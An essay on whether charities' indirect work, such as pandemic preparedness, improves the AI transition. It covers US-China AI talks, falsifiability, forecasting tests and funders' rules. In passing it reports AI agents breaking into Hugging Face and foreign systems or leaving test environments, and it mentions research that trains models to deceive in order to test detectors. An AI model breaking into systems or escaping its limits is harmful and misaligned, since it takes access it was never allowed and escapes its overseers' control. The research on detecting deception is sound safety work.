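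VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute might satisfy the agreement. The similar wording is some evidence that templates survive a change of president, but it is too vague to commit either government to much.

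The talks about AI itself grew out of trade negotiations. China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. They had also been discussing tariffs.

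When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are almost identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The announcement also covered easing tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, farm trade, investment and rare earths. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) explains that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

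Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging methods would be more useful than issuing a general statement, but also riskier, because a good test for a dangerous ability reveals what the tester knows about it. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) similarly proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

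Relations over AI worsened in the same weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Xi still told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* also reports that Beijing had proposed its own export controls on some Chinese AI tools, including ones capable of hacking.

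United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December there seems to have been no public report that it took place, and the incident channel still had no announced rules. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the two governments argued beforehand about rare earths and about new Chinese rules that Washington says endanger American companies.

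### Trust, bargaining or alarm

George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit's business meetings, suggests that the US and Chinese governments may start with farm trade because it is relatively easy, and that early results "can also build more mutual trust" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A joint trade board first met on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The working group reached no specific agreements, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, and even a large soybean purchase would be a poor signal of how China would treat a limit on AI.

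Nothing the Americans did in November suggests that they had come to trust China about AI. They tightened the chip rules between those two meetings. In the interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump and Xi seem to get on well, which may make meetings easier to arrange, but that trust is personal and could disappear when either man leaves power.

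Bargaining explains more, since the same officials handled AI and tariffs and the two governments announced the results together. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the AI dialogue "integral" to a wider relationship of strategic stability. Beijing could therefore suspend the dialogue when other parts of that relationship go badly, as it suspended the climate talks in 2022. But there is no sign of an exchange, such as a tariff cut that China received for agreeing to an AI incident channel. The channel requires so little of either side that both may have agreed to it without getting anything in return.

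The AI talks also look a little like spillover in Haas's sense, because officials who negotiate about chips can hardly avoid discussing AI. But the talks came out of commerce, and there is no sign that cooperation on health or climate, the fields where donors to other causes mostly work, led to them.

Shared alarm best explains the topics of the talks. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed the risks of out-of-control AI agents and of cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks an agent getting into another country's systems without permission is a likely reason to use the channel. The Australian breach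 can't have prompted the plan, because the Australian government announced the breach on 24 September and American officials had described the incident line before Trump and Xi met, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes.

Alarm can't be the whole explanation either. American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, two years before these incidents, and frightened governments would probably have agreed by December on what counts as an incident. Most likely, the incidents gave the two governments a subject, and the trade talks were a convenient place to discuss it. If the trade truce collapses in January and the AI talks continue, alarm is probably what sustains them. If China cancels the AI talks over tariffs or chips, their link to trade matters more.

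Chris McGuire, a former American security official also quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. That seems achievable within those limits, since the 1963 hotline didn't require Washington and Moscow to trust each other.

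This history is mostly discouraging for the pandemic charity. Its officials' foreign friends would be in health ministries, while a treasury secretary and a vice-premier run the AI talks. Such a friendship can occasionally reach a head of state, as Chazov's did, but a donor who wants to build networks for AI would do better to bring together American and Chinese scientists who already work on it.

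Health offers a template for sharing reports of serious incidents between countries. Triolo says that Washington and Beijing would each have to make their own companies report such incidents, which depends on their competence at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other. Health officials faced the same problem when they revised the WHO's International Health Regulations in 2005. Under those rules, a country that detects an unusual outbreak must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

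An AI version could replace the disease questions with ones about whether an agent had left its test environment or entered a foreign system. It wouldn't guarantee honesty, since the regulations were in force when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan and governments still dispute whether China shared what it knew quickly enough. Anyone can copy the rules now, without waiting for health cooperation to improve, so their usefulness for AI is no reason to give a health programme another million dollars. Paying a few people who know the regulations well to draft an AI version would probably cost far less.

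## Whether these claims can be tested

The AI transition will happen at most once, and nobody will see how it would have gone without the pandemic charity's training. Critics say this makes the adviser's claim impossible to test. They may be making any of four objections, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

### Four complaints

The harshest criticism of these claims is that no observation could count against them. The philosopher Karl Popper thought a theory was scientific only if some observation could contradict it, and he argued that Alfred Adler's psychology failed this test. A follower of Adler can explain why one man pushes a child into a river and why another jumps in to save the child by saying that each felt inferior and needed to prove he dared to do it. An adviser makes the same mistake by saying that a ministry's quick response to an AI incident shows the training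 worked, and that a slow response shows the ministry needs more of it.

Other claims can be tested, but only after the transition, and even then we would learn very little from the outcome. Suppose a good transition has a 50% chance without the training and a 50.0000001% chance with it, an improvement of one in a billion. A good outcome is then almost exactly as likely whether or not the adviser is right. Historians could learn more from the ministry's records than from the outcome.

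A milder complaint is that people could test part of the claim today but haven't. For example, researchers could give a simulated AI incident to officials who have done outbreak exercises and to similar officials who haven't, and see which group acts sooner. That would take months and require no advanced AI. The COVID-19 comparisons, in which scores for exercises barely correlated with deaths, are only a rough substitute. Anyone can also apply Lewis's recursion test now by checking whether a fund's new reason has changed its grants.

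The last complaint is that defenders rewrite the claim each time it fails. Popper condemned this, but his colleague Imre Lakatos thought it was sometimes reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict what will appear in the night sky. An astronomer also has to assume where the planets are and how heavy they are. If a prediction fails, those assumptions may be wrong, so the astronomer can keep the laws and revise the assumptions.

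Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one had strayed from its predicted path. Their explanation for Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, close to where the calculations put it. For Mercury they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos called a series of theories degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. He thought Marxism was degenerating because its defenders explained each surprise with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

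Like Newton's laws, the claim that most of the future's value depends on the AI transition predicts nothing about a health ministry on its own. The charity's theory of change has to supply a prediction, such as that trained officials will react faster. If they don't, the adviser can say that the benefit comes through the officials' foreign contacts, and if those contacts don't help, that it comes through public trust. Each version might be testable, but the series is degenerating unless one of them predicts something that then happens. Kankyoku did better when he withdrew his explanation of why Claude treats animals well.

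Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating series of theories, since it can recover. A physicist can work without a deadline, but a donor has to decide each year whether to renew a grant.

### Why a claim has to risk something

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that the training speeds up a government's response to AI incidents. The ministry then handles an incident quickly. If a quick response is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 7, and the donor's confidence rises to 6/13, or about 46%. If a quick response is equally likely either way, the donor's confidence stays at 30%.

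A quick response can support a claim only if a slow one would count against it. Suppose a donor is 30% confident in a claim, and a quick response has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A quick response should then raise the donor's confidence to about 46%, and a slow one, which has chances of 40% and 70%, should lower it to about 20%. An adviser who counts quick responses as support but explains away slow ones is ignoring evidence against the claim.

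### Thorstad's case

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made several of these criticisms about predictions of existential catastrophe, though not about the indirect benefits of pandemic work. They apply more strongly to an adviser who relies on such predictions to show how much is at stake, because the adviser also has to show that the training matters.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that a strong claim about the future starts with a tiny probability, and that its defenders need evidence to raise it. His example is a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Nobody can disprove this claim, but it doesn't deserve even a 1% chance, because it has countless rivals and they can't all be true.

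David Thorstad thinks much of the evidence points to a lower total risk. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war have all turned out unlikely to kill everybody. Effective altruists then worried more about AI and engineered diseases, where there is less evidence to check, a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Pierson suggested that worry ought to concentrate on dangers that nobody can rule out. Thorstad agreed that this follows if we already know the total risk is high. Otherwise, he argued, each danger that turns out to be small is a reason to lower our estimate of the total.

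AI has become easier to examine since then. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 left detailed records of what such systems do, although the records don't show that AI could kill everyone.

Thorstad also accuses some defenders of the singularity hypothesis of changing their claims. The hypothesis originally held that AI's abilities would grow at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond ours. On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, he complained that people had answered his criticism by defending a "weak" version, in which AI reaches AGI without accelerating growth. He told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky had made a bigger reversal. Yudkowsky first warned that tiny self-copying machines would kill us unless somebody built superintelligent AI, but later warned that the AI itself would kill us if it wasn't stopped.

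Changing one's mind isn't always evasive, and the weak version may be true. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence for the original hypothesis, which predicted acceleration, but a faster pace at one company is still far from abilities well beyond ours. Thorstad is just as hard on sceptics who say AI will never do something that it then does six months later.

Thorstad's most useful argument for a donor is about what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a defender concedes that the evidence is poor but says that a 1% chance of being right is enough when the stakes are enormous. He points out that each use of the gambit greatly reduces the expected benefit. The adviser who made a cautious count of future people put the charity's effect on AI at 100,000 lives, compared with 200 saved directly. Suppose the adviser took for granted that the training lasts until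 it matters and that faster governments improve the transition. If the first assumption has only a 1% chance of being true, the 100,000 falls to 1,000. If the second also has only a 1% chance, it falls to 10.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He said that a hypothesis can be inconclusive without being negligible, and that he finds endless carols much less credible than the idea that humanity will be safe if it gets through a dangerous period. He is right about the first point, but a donor still needs an argument for a probability of 1% rather than one in a million, and the size of the stakes doesn't provide one.

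Thorstad says bad claims survive because donors get so little feedback. He told Into AI Safety that a company selling something nobody wants will lose money, but that in philanthropy "everybody tells you what you want to hear". Donors who want to know when they are wrong have to arrange for feedback themselves.

### What a donor can check

A donor can't test the last step, from a better-prepared government to a better transition. The steps before it are easier to test.

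The simplest method is to write down, before funding the work, what should happen by a certain date and what would count as failure. Medical trials show why it matters to do this in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 did. Other things also changed, but a likely reason for the drop is that researchers could no longer choose the most favorable outcome afterwards.

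A charity can defeat this method by choosing milestones it is sure to reach. Tarsney gives two examples of predictions about the distant future that are easy to get right but useless to a donor. One is that there will be more than 100 stars a billion years from now, which nobody can affect. The other is that pointing a laser at the sky tonight will send light through some distant region of space, which we can affect but doesn't matter. "We will train 400 officials" is similar to the laser prediction. The charity can make it come true, but the training matters only if the officials later act differently.

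To find out whether they did, a donor can use process tracing, a method from political science for searching a single case for traces that a cause would have left. Stephen Van Evera named several of its tests, including hoop tests and smoking-gun tests. A claim that fails a hoop test is rejected, but passing proves little. For example, if the training explains a ministry's quick response, at least one trained official should have taken part in it. A smoking gun is strong evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true without one. An email telling colleagues to follow the procedure from the March exercise would be a smoking gun, though officials often follow a procedure without mentioning where they learned it.

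The table starts from 30% confidence that the training explains the quick response. The assumed chance that a trained official would have taken part is 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The assumed chance that the email would exist is 20% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false.

| Test | Confidence if the trace is there | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: a trained official took part | 40% | 5% |
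| Smoking gun: an email cites the exercise | 90% | 26% |

Process tracing needs records like the Medicare emails, which governments often keep secret. An investigator who hopes to show that the training made a difference may also read too much into a vague email, so it helps to say beforehand which documents would count as evidence.

When the result a donor cares about is years away, economists sometimes predict it from earlier results. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang described one way to do this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), using a job-training experiment in California. They worked out how people's employment in the first year and a half related to their employment over nine years, and found that the early results alone would have given a good estimate of the programme's nine-year effect.

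This works only if the programme affects the later outcome entirely through the early ones, and if the early and late outcomes are related in the same way as before. The approach failed badly in the 1980s, when doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them, but a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The problem is worse for AI because no country has been through the transition, so nobody has data on the later outcome. A donor could still test whether scores in drills predict how departments handle ordinary cyberattacks.

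Forecasters can give an estimate before there are any results. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else happens first, for example the chance that a government acts within a day of an AI incident if it has an emergency unit, and the chance if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts are 60% and 40%. The unit may not be the cause of the 20-point difference, because well-run governments may be both quicker to act and more likely to set one up. A funder can avoid this problem by choosing at random which governments get a unit, among those that want one.

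Claims about the distant future are harder to test. Forecasters have shown skill mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that this skill extends to the fate of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who worry about AI and people who don't to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. Even the best questions would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Forecasting can therefore help us judge whether a ministry will pass a drill next year, but not whether the drill changes the chance of a good transition by one in a billion. Thorstad notes that governments and oil companies planning 50 or 100 years ahead often look for plans that hold up in many scenarios instead of assigning a single probability to the future.

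History can show whether a proposed mechanism has ever worked, but people tend to choose the cases that suit them. Thorstad asked Pierson and Gibert to imagine an American foundation in 1930 that stopped feeding the hungry in order to help future generations. He doubted it would have foreseen the Second World War and thought it might well have funded eugenics, which many rich Americans supported. Pierson replied that effective altruists had done better, since they worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people did. Thorstad answered that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity, unlike COVID-19.

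Both of them could have cited the real Rockefeller Foundation. In the 1930s its scientists developed a yellow fever vaccine, and it also funded eugenic research in Germany. A fairer method is to set a rule for choosing cases before looking at their outcomes. For instance, a researcher could list every national emergency unit that rich countries set up between 1950 and 2000 and count how many later helped in an emergency of a different kind.

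### One grant from start to finish

Suppose a fund is considering a $1 million grant for 2027 to the emergency-planning unit in a prime minister's office. The unit already prepares for floods and power cuts. Its head says the grant matters mainly because training officials in other departments will help the government respond quickly to AI incidents.

The fund values grants in lives so that it can compare them. It expects the better flood planning to be worth 80 lives, and the quicker response to AI to be worth another 480 if the head's theory is right. Nobody can check the 480, because it covers every step from a quick response to a better transition, so the fund writes the number down and promises not to change it. It gives the theory a 30% chance of being right, which makes the grant worth 80 + 0.3 × 480, or 224 lives. The same million would save 200 lives through GiveWell's charities,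 so the fund makes the grant.

Ten departments want the training. The fund draws lots to choose which five the unit trains in 2027, and the unit trains the rest in 2028. Before the work starts, independent forecasters estimate how likely each of three results would be if the theory is right, and how likely each would be if it is wrong.

| Date | Prediction | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
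| 30 June 2027 | The unit has a written plan naming who may disconnect a government system in an AI incident, and government lawyers have confirmed that power | 90% | 50% |
| 15 December 2027 | In a surprise drill, at least four of the five trained departments get a warning to that person within 24 hours, and at most two of the untrained ones do | 70% | 20% |
| 31 December 2028 | If a real AI incident has happened, emails or minutes show officials using the plan | 40% | 10% |

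If the theory is wrong, the forecasters still give the plan a 50% chance, because the government might write one anyway. They give the drill 20%, because officials could get better at drills without getting better at handling real emergencies.

In January 2028 the fund decides whether to pay for another year. If a second million would buy the same benefits, and the two results are independent apart from their link to the theory, the decision looks like this:

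| What happened in 2027 | Confidence in the theory | Value of another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No plan by June | 8% | 118 lives |
| Plan ready, drill failed | 22% | 188 lives |
| Plan ready, drill passed | 73% | 430 lives |

The funding ends if the plan is late or the drill fails, because the money would then save more lives through GiveWell's charities. If both predictions come true, the fund renews its support, and a real incident in 2028 could raise its confidence to 92% or lower it to 64%. The results of the plan, the drill and the incident would not test the figure of 480.

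The promise about the 480 matters because the fund could justify the grant after any result by raising that number. If the fund changed it to 4,800, another year would beat GiveWell's charities as long as the theory had more than a 2.5% chance of being right, so the funding would continue even if the plan were missing.

If the drill fails, the head of the unit will probably have an explanation, such as that some trained staff had changed jobs or the minister was abroad. The fund should say beforehand that it won't accept these excuses, since either could happen in a real emergency. A better explanation might be that officials understood the warning but had no authority to contact the minister at night. The fund can take that seriously if it comes with a new prediction, as the explanation for Uranus did. For example, the head might predict that the same departments will pass a second drill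 in March 2028 once officials have that authority. The unit can run that drill from its own budget, and the fund can reconsider if the departments pass.

The drills are worth running if they cost less than about $180,000. A fund that renewed regardless of the results would expect to save 224 lives with its second million. A fund that follows the rule has a 26% chance of renewing and saving 430 lives, and a 74% chance of saving 200 through GiveWell's charities, for an average of about 260. Saving the extra 36 lives at $5,000 each would otherwise cost about $180,000. A fund that believes the shortest AI forecasts should hold the drill in spring 2027, even though the unit will have had less time to train anyone.

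### The same complaint about direct AI work

Defenders of indirect work often reply that direct AI safety work is no easier to test. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who didn't believe that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell whether giving MIRI $1,000 cuts the chance that AI kills us all by 1 in 10¹⁷ or by only 1 in 10⁶⁵. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, the donation would be excellent at the first figure and worthless at the second.

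The reply is right about the last step. Neither the pandemic charity nor a team that learns to detect when a model is deceiving its users can show that its work improved the transition. But the team can test more of the earlier steps. It can train a model to deceive and see whether its method catches the deception, although the method might still miss deception that nobody planted. SecureBio could check whether GPT-5.5 gave dangerous answers. A group that campaigns for a law on incident reports can see whether legislators pass it and whether companies then report incidents sooner, which OpenAI failed to do in Australia.

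The pandemic charity is several steps further from affecting the AI transition than these groups are. Some AI work, such as research on regulatory burdens, is just as indirect and deserves the same doubt.

If two projects share an untestable last step, a donor can still compare their effects on AI. Suppose a governance group and the pandemic charity both hope to give a government the ability to stop a dangerous release within a day, and that a million dollars has a 10% chance of achieving this through the group and 1% through the charity. The group's effect on AI is then ten times the charity's, whether that ability is worth a thousand lives or a billion. But to compare the group with bednets, the donor has to know what the ability is worth.

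So the reply doesn't make the indirect claims more credible. It weakens the case for both direct and indirect AI work when a donor compares them with bednets, and the case for indirect work is still weaker wherever direct work has passed more tests. The reply does succeed against a critic who demands proof from the pandemic charity but not from an AI safety group. That objection doesn't apply to Thorstad, who is sceptical of both.

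The long-run effects of bednets are just as hard to test, but a donor who chooses bednets because they prevent deaths doesn't rely on those effects.

Unlike most AI safety groups, the pandemic charity could still do good if it has no effect on AI, because it may prevent deaths in an outbreak. A method for detecting deception that doesn't work may help nobody. This is a good reason for a donor who distrusts every claim about the transition to consider the charity, but that donor should compare it with bednets only on the deaths it prevents, without the extra lives the adviser adds.

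## How funders and career advisers use the standard

A fund with dozens of applicants needs a general rule for how much weight to give a project's effect on the AI transition. It could make that effect the only test, the main test, or a tie-breaker between projects that are good on their own terms, or it could consider it in only one of its several budgets.

Suppose a fund has $12 million, and six applicants each ask for $4 million. Two are AI groups and two run bednet programmes. The fund's staff score how much good each grant would do for people and animals alive now, first through the project's own aim and then through its effect on AI. For the AI groups these are the same benefit, so the fund counts it once. The bednet programmes would cover the same districts, so the fund can pay for only one of them.

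| Applicant | Own aim | Effect on AI | AI only | AI first | Tie-breaker | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that tests AI models | 60 | 60 | $4m | $4m | – | $4m |
| Group that drafts AI laws | 30 | 30 | $4m | – | – | – |
| Pandemic charity | 65 | 25 | $4m | $4m | $4m | – |
| Bednets through a contractor | 80 | 0 | – | – | – | $4m |
| Bednets through the health ministry | 78 | 5 | – | $4m | $4m | – |
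| Cage-free egg campaign | 70 | 1 | – | – | $4m | $4m |

Under "AI only", the fund picks the three projects with the highest scores for effect on AI. Under "AI first", it adds each project's two scores but triples the AI score, because it gives some weight to future people. Under "tie-breaker", it ranks projects by their own aims and looks at AI only when two scores are within three points of each other, as the bednet programmes' scores are. Under "separate budgets", three managers get $4 million each, one for people alive now, one for animals and one for the AI transition, and each ignores the other two goals.

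### What each rule assumes

Using AI as the only test makes sense if effects on AI are so large that all other effects are negligible, and if the fund can tell which projects have them. Someone who counts 100 trillion future people may accept the first condition, but that doesn't establish the second. The rule also doesn't let the fund take its promises to donors into account.

Putting AI first suits a fund that thinks AI matters most but still counts other benefits. However, a small change in the staff's guesses can change who gets the money. In the example, the ministry's bednets beat the group that drafts AI laws by 93 points to 90. If the staff had scored the bednets' effect on AI at 3 instead of 5, the $4 million would have gone to that group.

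Using effects on AI only as a tie-breaker is better when guesses about them are much less reliable than measurements of direct benefit, or when nobody knows whether an effect helps or harms. A tie-breaker can't do much damage, but it will make little difference if AI does matter most.

Separate budgets appeal to people who reject the common unit. They may think there is no correct exchange rate between a hen's suffering and a child's life, or be too unsure of their moral views to allocate all the money according to one of them. The weakness of separate budgets is that they put projects with several benefits at a disadvantage. The pandemic charity gets nothing, although its simple total of 90 points is the highest in the table.

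The managers could fix this by sharing the cost. The manager for people alive now gets 20 points per million dollars from bednets, so the charity's 65 points are worth up to $3.25 million to that manager. The AI manager gets 15 points per million from the testing team, so the charity's other 25 points are worth up to about $1.67 million. Together they should be willing to pay up to about $4.9 million for a project that costs $4 million, provided the other applicants can use smaller grants.

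### Career advice at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours (2026), the best-known career adviser in effective altruism, describes the existential-scale dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". As of March 2026, its ranking begins with AI systems that seek power, people who use AI to seize power, and catastrophic pandemics. A group of emerging problems, such as the moral status of digital minds, comes next. War between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, disease in poor countries and climate change rank lower.

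*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how 80,000 Hours' founders started with global poverty in 2009, then considered factory farming and future generations, and had settled on AI by 2016. That year, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*.

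Most of this ranking depends on the claim that AI work outweighs other work. Malaria is low on the list because 80,000 Hours thinks an extra person can do more good elsewhere, and the effect of malaria work on the AI transition isn't a factor in the ranking. The adviser's standard appears in a couple of places. Pandemics rank high partly because AI may make biological weapons easier to build, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people who prefer to work on factory farming look for ways to make AI shrink the problem.

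80,000 Hours says it would rank factory farming and global health higher if it gave up four views: that AI will soon transform the world, that catastrophic risks deserve special attention, that all future generations matter, and that very uncertain projects can be worth backing. If it also stopped giving moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But someone who cares only about people alive today and expects transformative AI by 2030 could plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top.

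An individual also has to consider which job suits them. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times as much impact in a job that fits them better, which could easily justify working on a lower-ranked problem.

80,000 Hours has removed three broad areas of work from its list of problems: improving institutional decision-making, building effective altruism and research on global priorities. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that these are ways of solving other problems, and that 80,000 Hours had never known how to rank them against the problems they help with. It still considers them very important. Anyone who tries to place the pandemic charity's training on a list of causes faces the same difficulty.

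80,000 Hours calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem. But it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it warns that its views on them will probably go out of date. It also lists an "AI-focused internal culture" among its values. It could still notice if AI turned out to be less dangerous than it had thought, but it would be slow to notice if another problem became more pressing.

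### Separate funds at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's practice is closest to separate budgets. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the vast majority of the work supported by its Navigating Transformative AI fund is still aimed at preventing catastrophes. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) was written by a deputy director in the global catastrophic risks division, which includes both this fund and the biosecurity fund. Global health has its own money, so a malaria programme doesn't have to show that it helps with AI. Separate funds don't prove that anybody has divided the budget by moral outlook, since another reason to separate them is that specialists work better in their own fields.

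Coefficient Giving is increasing its health funding. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) reports a $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving says it expects other donors to bring much more money later and wants charities to expand in time to use it.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $10–30 million, equal to 1–3% of the GiveWell commitment, for work on global health in a world that AI has transformed. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on that possibility. Applicants could propose, for example, to help poor countries prepare to run clinical trials of large numbers of AI-designed drugs, or to study how governments could raise taxes if AI reduced wages.

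The adviser considers how global health work will affect AI, but these projects are about AI's effects on global health. Coefficient Giving still considers who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. A funder can therefore take transformative AI very seriously and continue to judge health work by its effects on health.

GiveWell seems not to have published a general view on how transformative AI should affect its grants, though it may have one. It does, however, use AI to check its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell staff had AI models criticise their work in six areas of grantmaking. One useful suggestion was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell credits to bednets. That could change GiveWell's estimate of lives saved, but it has nothing to do with whether bednets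 improve the AI transition.

Under MacAskill's 2025 proposal, work on global health and animal welfare would also continue. He wanted effective altruism to make the AI transition a major focus and to take up neglected subjects such as AI welfare, the character of AI systems, concentration of power and the governance of space. He did not propose funding bednets according to their effect on AI, but he thought people in the older fields should plan for AI too, for instance by working out how the poorest could share in its benefits.

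### Pressure to mention AI

The big funders' published policies don't require health charities to help with AI, but charities may still feel they have to. In 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities described pressure on projects outside AI to show large results within a couple of years or to fit a future shaped by AI. They had heard people in other fields doubt their own projects, and potential funders doubt whether such projects were worth paying for.

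This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers' employer, Rethink Priorities, has an interest in the subject. It raises money for its work on global health and animal welfare, and wanted at least $9.3 million for 2026. But it also raises money for research on AI, so it could gain from the pressure as well.

Pressure for quick results can improve a plan if it makes a charity cut work that will arrive too late, but a fixed deadline can also exclude the better project. Suppose one project does 100 units of good after two years and another does 300 units after eight. The quick project is better only if the relevance discount is above about 17% a year. A funder who won't fund anything that takes longer than two years is assuming a discount at least that high, probably without calculating it.

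Pressure to fit an AI future can also change what organizations actually do. A reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* suggested that animal groups might bet heavily on futures with transformative AI, because the prospects for animals without it are so poor. A group that accepted this would drop some of its present campaigns. A health charity that expects AI to produce new drugs quickly might spend less on finding drugs and more on getting regulators ready to approve them.

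The simplest check is to delete every mention of AI from a grant application and see what else would have to change. If the staff, places, timetable and budget would all stay the same, the charity has probably only changed its wording. An exception is a project that suited an AI future from the start, as DNA screening did, but then the charity should be able to explain why it rejected the alternatives.

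Charities have a strong incentive to reword their grant applications. Suppose a paragraph about AI takes two days to write and raises the chance of winning a $500,000 grant from 20% to 25%. Those two days are worth $25,000 to the charity, so nearly every applicant will write the paragraph, and the funder will learn almost nothing from it.

Published examples of what a funder likes make such paragraphs easier to write, though they also help honest applicants understand the scheme. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice about Coefficient Giving's call, advised faculty to review the funder's long list of sample projects. But Coefficient Giving is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, such as a particular person who will use the findings to make an important decision. That is harder to fake, because a funder can contact the person.

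### Honesty and focus

A charity that really does change its plans for the sake of AI has a different problem, because its donors and partners may not know about the change. Suppose it moves its bednets from a district with a lot of malaria to one whose officials have more say over AI, and saves 150 lives per million dollars instead of 200. A donor who gives $10,000 expecting to save two children now saves 1.5 on average. If the charity's appeal mentions only children, it misleads that donor even if every sentence is true.

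Partners can lose out as well. A health ministry might release 40 officials for a week of outbreak training without knowing that the charity had designed the week around an AI emergency. The officials would spend less time on outbreaks than the ministry expected, and it might refuse the next invitation. Parents in Pakistan became more suspicious of vaccinators after learning that the CIA had used a hepatitis vaccination drive in 2011 as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Preparing officials for AI is harmless by comparison, but people who discover one hidden purpose may reasonably wonder about others.

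A donor's private motive doesn't have to mislead anybody. If a donor funds bednets only because of their supposed effect on AI, and the charity distributes them as before, its other supporters and the ministry get what they were promised. The charity owes them an explanation once the motive affects where it works, what it teaches or how it spends their money. It can ask whether they would object if they knew.

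A second purpose can make a charity worse at its job, even if the charity is open about it. The best trainer for an outbreak exercise may know little about AI, and a manager with two goals can excuse failure at one by pointing to the other. Coefficient Giving's new health funds will instead each have a general manager who is accountable for solving one problem and has the authority and budget to do it.

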